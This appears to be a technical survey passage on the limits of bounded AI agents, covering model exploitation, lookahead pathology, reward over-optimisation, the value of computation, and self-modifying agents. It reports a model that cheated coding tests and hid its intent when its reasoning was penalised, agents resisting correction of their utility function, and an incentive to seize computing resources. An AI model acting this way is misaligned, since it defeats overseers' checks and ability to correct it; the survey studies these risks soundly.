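More search can still be worthwhile. Suppose the true values of plans and the model's errors about them are independent, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of ten plans appears to be 2.18 better than the average plan but is really 1.09 better. The best-looking of 1,000 appears to be 4.58 better but is really 2.29 better. With more search, the agent overestimates its chosen plan by more, but the plan is also better.

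The result is different if the model has rare, large errors. Suppose the model is exactly right about 999 plans in every 1,000, whose values again follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It values the remaining plan at 10 when its true value is −5. An agent that finds such a plan will almost certainly choose it:

| Plans considered | Chance of finding an overrated plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
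|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.47 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.97 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | −5.00 |

Searching 100 plans instead of 10 helps, but beyond that the search mostly finds plans that score well because the model is wrong, a problem called model exploitation. It is especially likely when the model was trained mainly on successes. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a video model that predicted a robot would grasp and lift a milk carton, when the real attempt had failed. Nothing in the predicted video looked wrong. A planner that relied on such a model would have no basis for rejecting the failed grasp.

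Model exploitation isn't inevitable. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-jointed arm has to swing itself up. It suggests the differences were small because the planner looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan after every real observation. The comparison covered only one task, and the model may be less accurate on others.

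### Lookahead pathology

An agent can also search more by looking further ahead. In the early 1980s, researchers studying artificial board games found that this sometimes made a program play worse, and called the effect lookahead pathology.

Suppose a player is in a losing position with ten possible moves, all of which lose. A program misjudges 10% of positions, and its errors are independent. If it evaluates the current position directly, it wrongly predicts a win 10% of the time. If it looks one move ahead and takes the best result, it predicts a win whenever it misjudges any of the ten resulting positions, which happens about 65% of the time. If all ten errors had the same cause, so that the program misjudged either every position or none, it would wrongly predict a win only 10% of the time.

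Looking ahead usually helps in real games, partly because neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) studied lookahead pathology, where searching deeper leads to worse decisions. They found it was worst with many possible moves per turn, little similarity between nearby positions, and an evaluation with few distinct scores. It wasn't widespread in real games, but they found it in parts of chess and some versions of the board game kalah. Kroer and Sandholm, in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, also found the pathology in games with hidden information when the value estimates were noisy.

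Lookahead pathology is more of a practical problem for programs that find routes, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006). Studies of simpler search problems disagree about how to prevent it. *Thinking Too Much* reports that distance estimates that are never too high prevented it on small artificial search trees, while estimates that err on the high side prevented it in the eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile game. It adds that neither finding carries over well to route finding.

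Monte Carlo tree search can have the same problem. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) studies artificial games in which a single wrong move can turn a win into a loss. The games are modelled on chess, where over 90% of the alternatives to a best move reversed the outcome in 40–50% of the positions sampled. The paper proves that UCT, a common form of Monte Carlo tree search, can choose worse moves as it searches more, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. This happens because UCT averages the results below each move, and deep in the tree, winning positions become about equally common after good and bad moves.

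However, the proof requires a very large exploration bonus. For a search of 1,000 positions, the bonus's constant must be at least 8,500, compared with about 1.4 in the usual formula. With a bonus this large, the search explores moves almost evenly and never concentrates on the better ones. Nguyen and Ramanujan give more reason for concern, because they report pathological behaviour in experiments on a range of these games.

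Planning further ahead with a learned world model can help or hurt performance. *HaM-World* (2026) tested models trained on four control tasks, changing only how many steps ahead the planner looked. Performance was best at between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the original setting of 6. Model error may not be the only reason, because longer plans are also harder to search with the same number of samples.

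By contrast, looking further ahead helped the robot that Alrasheed and colleagues studied. For distant goals, a planner that imagined five steps and replanned as it went succeeded in 30% of episodes, and one that imagined as far as the goal succeeded in 47%. Giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised success to 76%. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) also found that policies trained on longer imagined futures did better, within the range it tested. A planner that stops too early may miss the benefit of a detour, but one that looks too far relies on the model's least accurate predictions. Finding the best depth requires testing in the real environment, because the model's own forecasts can't show where they are wrong.

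### Heavy-tailed errors in the utility function

A search for the plan with the highest estimated utility tends to favor overrated plans, whether the mistakes are about what is good or about the world. How much harm this does depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose an agent considers a million plans whose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance that its utility function overrates a plan by more than *x* is 1/*x*² for every *x* above 1. The best plan is worth about 5 more than the average plan, but the largest error is typically around 1,000. The agent's choice therefore depends almost entirely on the errors, and if these are unrelated to true values, the chosen plan is worth about as much as one picked at random.

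Developers of language models face a version of this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. To stop the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, they usually penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by relative entropy.

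In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) Suppose the chance that one of the original model's answers has a reward above *x* is 1/*x*². A new policy could behave exactly as before 99.9% of the time, and otherwise give answers with rewards above a million. This raises the average reward by about 2,000, but the relative entropy from the original model is only about

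$$0.001 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}\right) \approx 0.02$$

which is a tiny penalty. If the extreme rewards are errors, the new policy is no more useful than the old one. With even more extreme answers, the reward can rise without limit while the relative entropy shrinks towards zero. If rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase of 2,000 would require a relative entropy of two million.

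Kwa and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. If the errors have a light tail, like that of a bell curve, and are independent of true utility, then relaxing the penalty lets true utility rise without limit. The independence assumption is doubtful, though, because an answer that flatters the reader, for instance, may be both overrated and worse. In the existing reward models they examined, rewards appeared to have light tails. Their paper therefore shows that catastrophic failure is possible, but doesn't show that current reward models cause it. For such a failure to occur, training would also have to find the extreme answers, which the original model gives only once in a trillion attempts.

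Hibbard's ratings lie between 0 and 1, so they can't produce unlimited rewards, but a search can still find plans that are rated too highly. In the table of overrated plans, the chance that any plan appears to be worth more than 10 is extremely small, yet the agent still does worse as it searches more.

### Over-optimised reward models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in language models in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on labels from the large one, then either selected answers that the smaller models scored highly or trained a language model to produce such answers. As they optimised harder, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

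One of their methods was best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. They found that the large model's score roughly followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the relative entropy from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score is highest at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at *d* = α/β. For best-of-*n*, the relative entropy is about ln *n* − 1 when *n* is large. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the best choice would be to pick from about 150 answers. It would take around 24 million answers to undo the whole gain. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more data, withstood more optimisation.

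Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that performance can also rise and then fall when developers train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it, because the models often make the same mistakes. In the same way, an agent that searches hard for highly rated futures could exploit the errors that Hibbard's model people share.

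A model can also exploit a scoring rule that isn't learned. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model in training that learned to pass coding tests without solving the problems, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. Its written reasoning often included the plan, so a second model could detect it. When they also penalised reasoning that looked like cheating, the model exploited this imperfect measure too, by learning to hide its intentions while it went on cheating. Because imperfect measures can be exploited, some researchers have proposed limiting the optimisation itself. A quantilizer, for example, chooses at random among the better options instead of taking the one with the highest score.

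## How much a bounded agent should compute

An agent with a flawed model can do worse by searching harder. Even with a perfect model, more computation takes time the agent could spend acting, as when a gardener delays watering her plant to run more simulations.

### The value of a computation

Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a way to weigh the benefit of thinking against its cost. A computation affects the world only through the action the agent then takes, so its value is the expected improvement in that action minus the cost of the delay. For a single computation *C*,

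$$\text{VOC}(C) = E\bigl[\max_a \hat v_C(a)\bigr] - \max_a \hat v(a) - \text{cost}(C)$$

Here *v̂*(*a*) is the agent's current estimate of the value of action *a*, and *v̂_C*(*a*) is its estimate after the computation. If no result of the computation could change the agent's choice, the computation has negative net value, however much it would improve the estimates.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) analyses a simple case with two options. Suppose the gardener's familiar tomato variety succeeds half the time. Her world model implies a success rate for a new variety, but she hasn't worked it out and considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each simulated season with the new variety ends in success or failure. After *s* successes in *n* simulations, her estimate of its success rate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

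Before she simulates anything, both varieties are worth 0.5. If the first simulation succeeds, her estimate for the new variety rises to 2/3 and she will choose it. If it fails, the estimate drops to 1/3 and she will keep the familiar one. Her choice is then worth (2/3 + 1/2)/2 = 0.583 on average, an improvement of 0.083. If the time lost to each simulation lowers her payoff by 0.02, the first is worth running.

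A second simulation by itself is worthless. After one success, a failure would only return the estimate for the new variety to 0.5, the same as the familiar one, so she would have no reason to switch. Two more failures would lower it to 0.4 and give her a reason. The chance of this is 1/6, and switching would then save her 0.1, so being ready to run two more simulations is worth about 0.017. She needs the second of them only if the first fails, so she expects to run 1⅓ simulations. These would reduce her utility by about 0.027 on average, which is more than they are worth, so she should stop. If each simulation reduced her utility by 0.01, the expected loss would be 0.013 and she should go on. The same figures apply if her first simulation failed.

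A "myopic" rule, which treats every computation as the last one, would stop her after the first simulation with either penalty. Hay and colleagues proved that this rule never computes when the best rule would stop, but it often stops too early. They also proved that in this example, with a penalty of 0.01 per simulation, the best rule never runs more than 22 simulations. Knowing the new variety's exact success rate would improve her choice by only 0.125 on average, and the first simulation provides two-thirds of that.

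Hay and colleagues give an example in which an agent should give up more utility to computation than the decision is worth. Suppose the new variety's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability, and each simulation reduces the gardener's utility by 0.005. The best rule is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. About one time in 650, she will have equal numbers of each after 16 simulations. The seventeenth will bring the total reduction above the 0.083 that perfect knowledge would have been worth. She should run it anyway, because she can't recover the utility she has already lost, and equal successes and failures leave her with the same beliefs she started with.

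The value of a computation also depends on the agent's other options. Suppose one option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, a second is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with both values equally likely in each case, and the agent can learn one option's value before choosing. If a third option is worth 0, learning the first option's value improves the choice by 0.25 on average, and learning the second's doesn't improve it. If the third option is worth 1 instead, learning the first still gains 0.25, but learning the second gains 0.375. A rule that decides which option to investigate by scoring each one only on its own results therefore can't always be right. Bandit rules, like the one in UCT, also don't specify when to stop. The rules that Hay and colleagues derived from the value of computation did better than a standard bandit rule, both in one-off choices and in Go.

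*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents that operate software through its graphical interface. Thinking and acting are hard to separate for these agents because getting more information may require an action, such as opening a window.

### Deciding from one sample

If the first sample provides most of the benefit, an agent with many decisions to make may do best by taking very few samples for each. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) makes this argument about people. In many experiments, people's answers match the correct probabilities on average, but each person seems to decide after imagining only one or a few cases.

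In one example, a person has 100 seconds to make as many choices as possible between two options. Acting takes one second, and each correct choice earns $1. If imagining a case also takes a second, the person should guess. A hundred guesses earn $50 on average, whereas imagining one case before each choice leaves time for only 50 choices, which would earn $50 only if every one were right.

The result changes when imagining a case is quicker. Suppose the better option is correct with a probability that is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, and the person picks whichever option wins in most of the imagined cases. The average earnings are then:

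| Cases imagined per choice | Choices that are correct | 1 second per case | 0.1 seconds per case | 0.01 seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | **$50.00** | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 1 | 66.7% | $33.33 | **$60.61** | $66.01 |
| 3 | 70.0% | $17.50 | $53.85 | $67.96 |
| 5 | 71.4% | $11.90 | $47.62 | **$68.03** |
| 25 | 74.1% | $2.85 | $21.16 | $59.26 |

Even with unlimited thought, an agent would get only 75% of the choices right. Vul and colleagues suggest that acting might typically take people about ten times as long as imagining a case, though they call this speculation. At that ratio, imagining one case is best if mistakes carry no penalty. If each mistake loses the agent $1, imagining one case and imagining three are about equally good.

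A computer can simulate much faster than it can move a robot's arm, so it should draw more samples. But in this example the best number of samples grows only with the square root of the speed. An agent that can simulate 10,000 futures in the time it takes to act should still use fewer than 60 per choice. Vul and colleagues point out that errors in the model reduce the best number further, because they lower the accuracy that even unlimited sampling could reach.

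The argument for few samples is weaker when there are many options. With 32 options and fast sampling, Vul and colleagues found that the best number of samples was as high as 75. The argument is also weaker when a single decision matters much more than the time it takes. People seem to adjust for the stakes. Across 25 earlier studies, Vul and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between the amount at stake and the number of samples people appeared to use, though the studies also differed in other ways.

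The argument fails for rare catastrophes. Vul and colleagues assume that every mistake is equally bad, but an agent that decides whether to play Russian roulette by imagining one round will imagine surviving five times in six. Estimating the value of further computation doesn't automatically solve this problem. If the agent bases its estimate on the futures it has already sampled, and all of them were harmless, it will conclude that more sampling is pointless. Vul and colleagues suggest sampling high-stakes possibilities more often than they occur, an idea that Lieder and colleagues later developed into utility-weighted sampling.

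A sample here means an independent draw from the correct distribution, which may take a long calculation to produce. If the agent will choose again later, one reliable estimate of an action's value can require a whole search tree.

### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. The agent could ask whether that calculation is worth doing, then whether asking this was worthwhile, and so on without end. Even the second step often takes too much computation, because to find the best sequence of computations, an agent must consider every result each one might have and what it would compute next. This can be harder than the original decision.

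The usual reply is to stop the regress with a rule that takes little computation, such as the myopic rule. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that choosing computations optimally is intractable, but that some reasoning about what to compute can do better than no such reasoning or the full calculation. In *Learning to Select Computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) had a program learn such a rule from experience. They report that the rule was useful in a simulated emergency even after they counted the time spent applying it.

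This doesn't prove that the low-compute rule is the best one, but the agent doesn't need a proof to act. Its designers can compare rules in advance and amortize the computation over all the decisions the agent will make.

### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, turn this reply into a definition of rationality. They argue that designers control programs, not individual actions or computations, so the thing to optimise is the program:

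$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here *M* is the machine, *L_M* is the set of programs it can run, **E** is the range of environments the agent may face, weighted by their probabilities, and *V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on the machine. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs a program in *L_M* with the highest *V*. If the machine can hold only finitely many programs, at least one of them is bounded-optimal, though there may be no program that always takes the ideal action.

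A more familiar standard is to approximate the ideal calculation as closely as possible. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. It meets this standard perfectly, yet it loses every game because it runs out of time.

In a small example of theirs, an agent can use one of three decision procedures. It must act at a deadline that is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten seconds, and it scores nothing if its procedure hasn't finished:

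| Procedure | Quality of its decision | Seconds needed | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Second | 0.5 | 5 | **0.25** |
| Third | 0.7 | 7 | 0.21 |

The third procedure makes the best decisions but meets the deadline only 30% of the time, so the second is better for this machine. On a machine twice as fast, the third would be best.

Coming closer to the ideal can also make an agent worse, even when time isn't a problem. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, meeting more of the others may not improve the result. Similarly, correcting one error in an agent's calculation can make the answer less accurate if that error was compensating for another.

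Correcting one of an agent's errors can make its decision worse if another error was offsetting it. The agent that overlooked the chemical plant's shared power supply put the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 instead of about 1 in 200. Suppose it also believes that an accident would cost 500,000, when the true figure is 10,000. It then calculates an expected loss of 50, which happens to be right, and shuts the plant down. If its designers correct only the cost of an accident, the calculated loss falls to 1, so the agent keeps the plant running to save 20 and takes a net loss of 30 on average.

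This objection doesn't imply that improvements usually do harm, and it matters little once all the errors are small, because the greedy-policy bound then limits the loss whatever combination of errors remains. But a real agent may be too far from the ideal for that bound to help. If so, its designers need to test how each improvement affects the agent's decisions, rather than assume that a more accurate part makes a better agent.

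Bounded optimality avoids the objection because it judges the whole program by its results. But the designers must know which results are good and which environments the agent will face. If their tests leave out a rare disaster or score the agent with the wrong utility function, they will select the wrong program. They may also be unable to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian proved their theorems for simple decision procedures like the three in the table, and proposed a weaker, asymptotic version of bounded optimality as more practical.

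A further drawback for alignment is that a bounded-optimal program doesn't have to contain a utility function or a world model, so people who wanted to check its aims might find nothing to inspect. Russell and Subramanian accept that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. An agent that approximates Hibbard's equations may waste some computing power, but its designers can at least look at the utility function it is supposed to maximise.

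### Hibbard's self-modelling agent

Russell and Subramanian treat the machine as fixed, but an advanced agent might be able to buy more processors or rewrite part of its own code. Hibbard argues that the forward recursion from the first section can't evaluate such a change properly. To find out what it would choose with ten times the computing power, the agent would have to carry out the larger calculation on its present machine while the world kept changing. It also can't use its present model to calculate how much better a more accurate model would predict.

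His solution is for the agent to learn the value of such changes from its own past. For each earlier time step *i*, it looks at the utility it has achieved from then until the present step *t*:

$$pv(i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

Dividing by 1 − γ^(*t*−*i*+1) scales up the shorter records so that the agent can compare them with longer ones. The agent then pairs each past action with the value that followed, learns a model that predicts these values, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. Hibbard calls this a self-modelling agent because the values it learns to predict include the effects of its own abilities.

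For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent once added a processor, after which its utility over three steps was 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The formula gives a value of 6.9. On another occasion it added nothing, and its utility stayed at 0.5, which gives a value of 5.0. With enough cases like these, the agent can learn that adding processors tends to help, without working out what the larger machine would have computed. Hibbard compares this to chess, where researchers have found an approximate relationship between a program's search depth and its playing strength, and can use it to predict how well an improved program will play before anyone builds it.

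The agent could also raise these values by making people easier to please. Hibbard therefore has it rate each stretch of the past twice, once by the values people held just before the action and once by the values they held later. If the later ratings are higher, the agent treats the action as having changed people's standards and records a value of 0. The strictest of his three versions of this test rejects an action if the later ratings are higher at any time, and the other two use the average difference or its trend.

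An agent that has never expanded its resources has no record to learn from. Hibbard proposes a training stage in which the designers force various self-improvements on the agent, along with damage and acts of self-protection, so that it can observe their effects. Forcing these changes also makes the evidence more reliable, because an agent that added processors only when things were already going well might attribute its good luck to the processors.

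Even so, experience with small upgrades may be a poor guide to large ones. Doubling an agent's memory ten times in training shows little about what happens when it takes over a data centre. The method also depends on past outcomes, so it can't learn from a disaster that has never happened. Hibbard suggests adding parts of the forward recursion to the model as building blocks, which might help with both problems, but he doesn't show how well this would work.

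He acknowledges other weaknesses. The agent only approximately maximises expected utility, and something in its environment could tamper with it. His proof that an ideal agent would not modify itself assumes unlimited computing power, so it doesn't cover this agent. He says he has an ethical obligation to point out that the proposal is complex.

### The incentive to acquire computing power

Hibbard concludes that an agent that understands its own limits will act to increase its computing resources. More computing makes its approximations more accurate, which helps it maximise almost any utility function. In one of his examples, a machine built only to play chess well takes apart people's infrastructure, and even their bodies, to build more circuits.

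Competition makes the incentive stronger. Hibbard simulated two programs playing matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Each program used a table of past play to predict its opponent. The tables started at the same size, and a program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the resources and the other could never recover. The contest became stable when the programs made random choices more often, because no amount of computing can predict a fair coin. Hibbard therefore lets his agent choose at random when that has the highest expected value.

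Without an opponent, the incentive may be much weaker. In the gardener's first example, one simulation provided two-thirds of the benefit that any amount of computing could bring, so she would have little reason to buy a faster machine. In general, an agent should compute more only if the improvement in its actions is worth the resources used. But because extra precision takes so much computing, an agent with a great deal at stake could want enormous resources for a modest improvement.

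Hibbard leaves the incentive in place but argues that designers should never build resource acquisition into the program as a fixed rule, because the agent might then take resources from people regardless of the harm. The agent should acquire resources only when doing so raises its expected utility, which it calculates from people's ratings. If people would rate a future without electricity close to 0, the agent has a strong reason not to take their power stations.

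This protection is only as good as the ratings, and they may mislead the self-modelling agent because it measures its past success with its own utility function. Suppose a larger machine lets it search harder and, as hard searches tend to do, find plans that the people in its model overrate. The agent will record higher values after the upgrade, even if real people are worse off, and conclude that it should upgrade again.

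## Whether small approximation errors leave an agent aligned

Hibbard claims that computation can approximate human values as closely as one likes. That would reassure people only if a nearly accurate agent were also a nearly harmless one. The argument that it would be has four steps:

1. The agent's utility function captures what people want.
2. Its estimates of the value of its actions are nearly right.
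3. Its value loss is therefore small.
4. The agent is therefore safe.

Mathematicians have studied the step from nearly right estimates to a small value loss most closely, and under strict conditions they can prove it.

### Probably approximately aligned policies

The greedy-policy bound already limits the loss of an agent whose estimates are all within ε of the truth. Berdoz and Wattenhofer extend it to an agent that governs a society with an imperfect world model. They call an agent aligned if it always takes the actions that maximise expected discounted social welfare, where the welfare of a state combines the ratings that members of the society give it. No real agent can do this exactly, so they define an approximate version. Let *W*^π(*s*) be the expected discounted total of welfare if the agent follows policy π from state *s*. The policy is probably approximately aligned, with tolerances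 ε and δ, if for any state *s* the inequality

$$W^{\pi}(s) \ge \max_{\pi'} W^{\pi'}(s) - \varepsilon$$

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The "approximately" refers to ε, the welfare the agent may lose. The "probably" refers to δ, the chance that an unlucky sample of futures or people misleads it.

Their theorem gives a condition under which such a policy exists. If *p* is the true probability of each next state and *p̂* is the model's, the condition is

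$$\sup_{s,a} D\bigl(p(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot \mid s,a)\bigr) < \frac{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^4}{8\,(\Delta W)^2}$$

Here *D* is relative entropy, Δ*W* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible total welfare, and "sup" means that the limit applies to the worst combination of state and action. The policy is also computable, in the sense that the number of simulations and ratings it needs doesn't depend on how many states the world has. The theorem covers the average rating but not the minimum, which a sample of assessors can easily miss.

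Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove the theorem by constructing the policy. They adapt sparse sampling, which simulates every action several times at each level of a tree, to draw futures from the imperfect model and score them by asking a sample of people. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Drawing more futures and asking more people can make the errors from finite samples arbitrarily small, but it doesn't reduce the error from the model.

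That error grows in three stages. If the relative entropy at a node is *d*, the model misplaces at most √(*d*/2) of the probability, so the average welfare it predicts is wrong by at most 2Δ*W*√(*d*/2). Every level of the tree adds another error of this size, and discounting limits their sum to 1/(1 − γ) times a single one. The agent then acts on these estimates at every step, and the greedy-policy bound multiplies the error by 2/(1 − γ). The total loss is therefore at most

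$$\frac{4\,\Delta W \sqrt{d/2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Requiring this to be less than ε and solving for *d* gives the condition in the theorem. The loss grows with the square root of *d*, so solving for *d* involves squaring, which turns the (1 − γ)² in this formula into (1 − γ)⁴ in the condition.

### How accurate the model must be

Suppose designers will accept a loss of 10% of the welfare range. The theorem then requires the following accuracy:

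| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy must be below | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ nats | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ nats |
| Probability the model may misplace per step | 1 part in 4,000 | 1 part in 400,000 |
| Acceptable estimates for a fair coin | 0.49975 to 0.50025 | 0.4999975 to 0.5000025 |
| Tosses that give a typical error of that size | 4 million | 40 billion |

(A nat is the unit of relative entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms.)

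The tosses in the last row would teach the agent only one probability, but the theorem requires the same accuracy for every action in every state, including states that no society has ever been in. Ordinary mistakes far exceed the limit. When the gardener's model gave her unwatered plant a 0.75 chance of staying firm and the true chance was 0.5, the relative entropy was 0.14, more than a million times the limit for γ = 0.9. The agent that overlooked the chemical plant's shared power supply had an error of about 0.018, over 100,000 times the limit. A model that gives zero probability to anything that can happen always fails, because its relative entropy from the truth is infinite.

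This requirement is so strict partly because of the method of proof. Lobel and Parr's exact version of the simulation lemma implies that an agent that plans perfectly in its model loses at most 10% at γ = 0.99 if the model misplaces no more than about 1 part in 1,900 of the probability per step. That is about 200 times more lenient than 1 part in 400,000, so a better theorem is probably possible. But economists and political scientists are still far from being able to build a model of a whole society that is wrong by less than 1 part in 1,900 about every possible policy.

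The computation is also too large for any machine. With a perfect model, five actions, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's formulas give a tree 64 levels deep with about 63 billion samples per action at each node. Like the guarantee for ordinary sparse sampling, the theorem shows only that the number of samples is finite.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such policies could be a primary tool for social decisions, because the policies would only maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare". The model can only be as accurate as the best available knowledge of society, which limits the tolerance anyone can achieve. Designers also can't check the condition directly, because measuring the model's error exactly requires the true probabilities. Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest using a cautious estimate of the error instead. Their theorem also assumes that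 people can see and judge the entire state of society and that people's preferences never change. For these reasons, they put more hope in using the welfare estimates to block another policy's dangerous actions.

Nearly right estimates do imply a small loss of value, but only if "nearly right" means something much stronger than it does in ordinary forecasting. The proof also assumes that the agent keeps choosing in the same way, which may not be true of an agent that can change itself.

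### Ideal agents that can change themselves

An agent doesn't need access to its own code to change itself. It might persuade its operators to alter it, exploit a bug, or influence the design of the system that replaces it. If it changed its utility function, a guarantee about its original behaviour might no longer apply.

In his 2012 paper on model-based utility functions, Hibbard treated each choice as having two parts, an action in the world and the policy the agent will use next. He proved that an ideal agent has no reason to change its utility function or discount factor. Proposition 8.1 in his later book is a similar claim about an agent that has adequate computing resources and interacts with the world only through its observations and actions. The reason is that the agent judges each possible successor by its present utility function, and no successor can score higher than one that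 keeps following the best policy for that function.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compared three kinds of agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and showed that this reasoning depends on how the agent evaluates its future. Suppose someone offers the gardener a pill that would make every morning worth 1 to her, whatever her plant's state. With γ = 0.9 and firm leaves today, her best policy is to water every evening, which is worth about 7.3 in the long run.

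- A hedonistic gardener judges the future by the utility function she will have then. The pill is worth 10 to her, the highest possible total, so she takes it.
- An ignorant gardener judges the future by her present utility function but assumes that she will go on watering as before. The pill makes no difference to her estimate, so she may take it or leave it.
- A realistic gardener also uses her present utility function, but she foresees that after the pill she would have no reason to water. If she stopped, the future would be worth only about 5.2 by her present standards, so she refuses.

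Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by its original utility function. This is stronger than Hibbard's result, which showed that an optimal policy exists that never modifies itself. Hibbard's agent changes only if it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues' result holds however the agent breaks ties. They also note that Hibbard's statement is true even of ignorant agents, which can damage themselves by accident.

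The guarantee has limits even for an ideal agent. It covers only the situations the agent reaches, so a later policy may contain bad instructions for situations that should never come up. It also covers changes to the agent's utility function but not to its observations. In one example, a chess-playing program finds a command that sets its utility to 1. A realistic program won't use the command, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it will tamper with the board so that it appears to have won.

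A physical agent also has more contact with the world than Hibbard's proposition allows, because it must store its memory somewhere. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring concluded that agents can't always tell whether the environment has altered their memories. Hibbard suggests that an agent could store keys in a small secure memory and use them to authenticate the rest of its memory. The agent would then have a reason to protect the secure memory.

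Stability also has a drawback, because a realistic agent protects a mistaken utility function as carefully as a correct one. If its designers try to correct an error in the function, the agent will resist, since the correction would lower its expected utility as judged by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent whose utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning.

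This is a particular difficulty for Hibbard, whose agent must relearn people's values from time to time. He noticed that if the agent chose each action by a fixed set of human values while its program kept updating those values, it might decide to remove the updates. His self-modelling agent is meant to avoid this conflict by learning to predict the results of the whole procedure, including the updates. It should then have no reason to remove them, but the proof about ideal agents doesn't cover this agent.

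### Imperfect agents that can change themselves

A realistic gardener whose estimates could each be wrong by 1.1 might rate the pill more highly than watering and take it after all. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out how much an agent could lose in this way. They considered four kinds of imperfection:

- An agent with imperfect optimisation chooses a course whose value is up to ε below the best.
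- An agent with a wrong utility function misjudges the utility of a history by up to ε.
- An agent with wrong beliefs misplaces up to ε of the probability at each step.
- An impatient agent uses a discount factor γ′ that is lower than the correct one, γ.

The table gives their bounds on the loss from any later time onward. The examples use γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, with γ′ = 0.98 for the impatient agent. The largest possible total is 100.

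| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimisation, at step *t* | min[ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)] | 0.01 at first, 100 after about 920 steps |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 |
| Impatience | about (2γ^*k* − 1)/(1 − γ), with *k* = −1/log₂γ′ | 42 |

Only the loss from imperfect optimisation grows with time, because a loss in the distant future counts for very little today. Suppose the agent considers installing new code that would work perfectly for 917 steps and then earn nothing. The loss would be 100 at that point, but discounting reduces it to 100 × 0.99⁹¹⁷, or just under 0.01, when the agent makes the choice. An agent that can be wrong by 0.01 may therefore install the code. The bound grows tenfold about every 229 steps, and heavier discounting makes it grow faster. With γ = 0.9, where the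 largest total is 10, the bound reaches that maximum after about 67 steps.

Tětek and colleagues contrast this with an agent that can't modify itself, which they assume stays within ε of the best policy after every history. If the agent only had to be within ε at the start, a fixed policy could also include an instruction to stop working after 917 steps. Self-modification is dangerous here because it lets the agent hand control to a successor that doesn't have to meet the same standard at every step. Designers could reduce the danger by testing each successor as strictly as the original, though they would have to look for faults that appear only much later.

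If an agent has wrong beliefs but optimises perfectly, its errors stay the same size, because it has no reason to adopt a policy that looks worse by its own beliefs. But those errors could already be large, since the bound on them is 99.5 out of 100, twice the simulation lemma's figure for a fixed policy.

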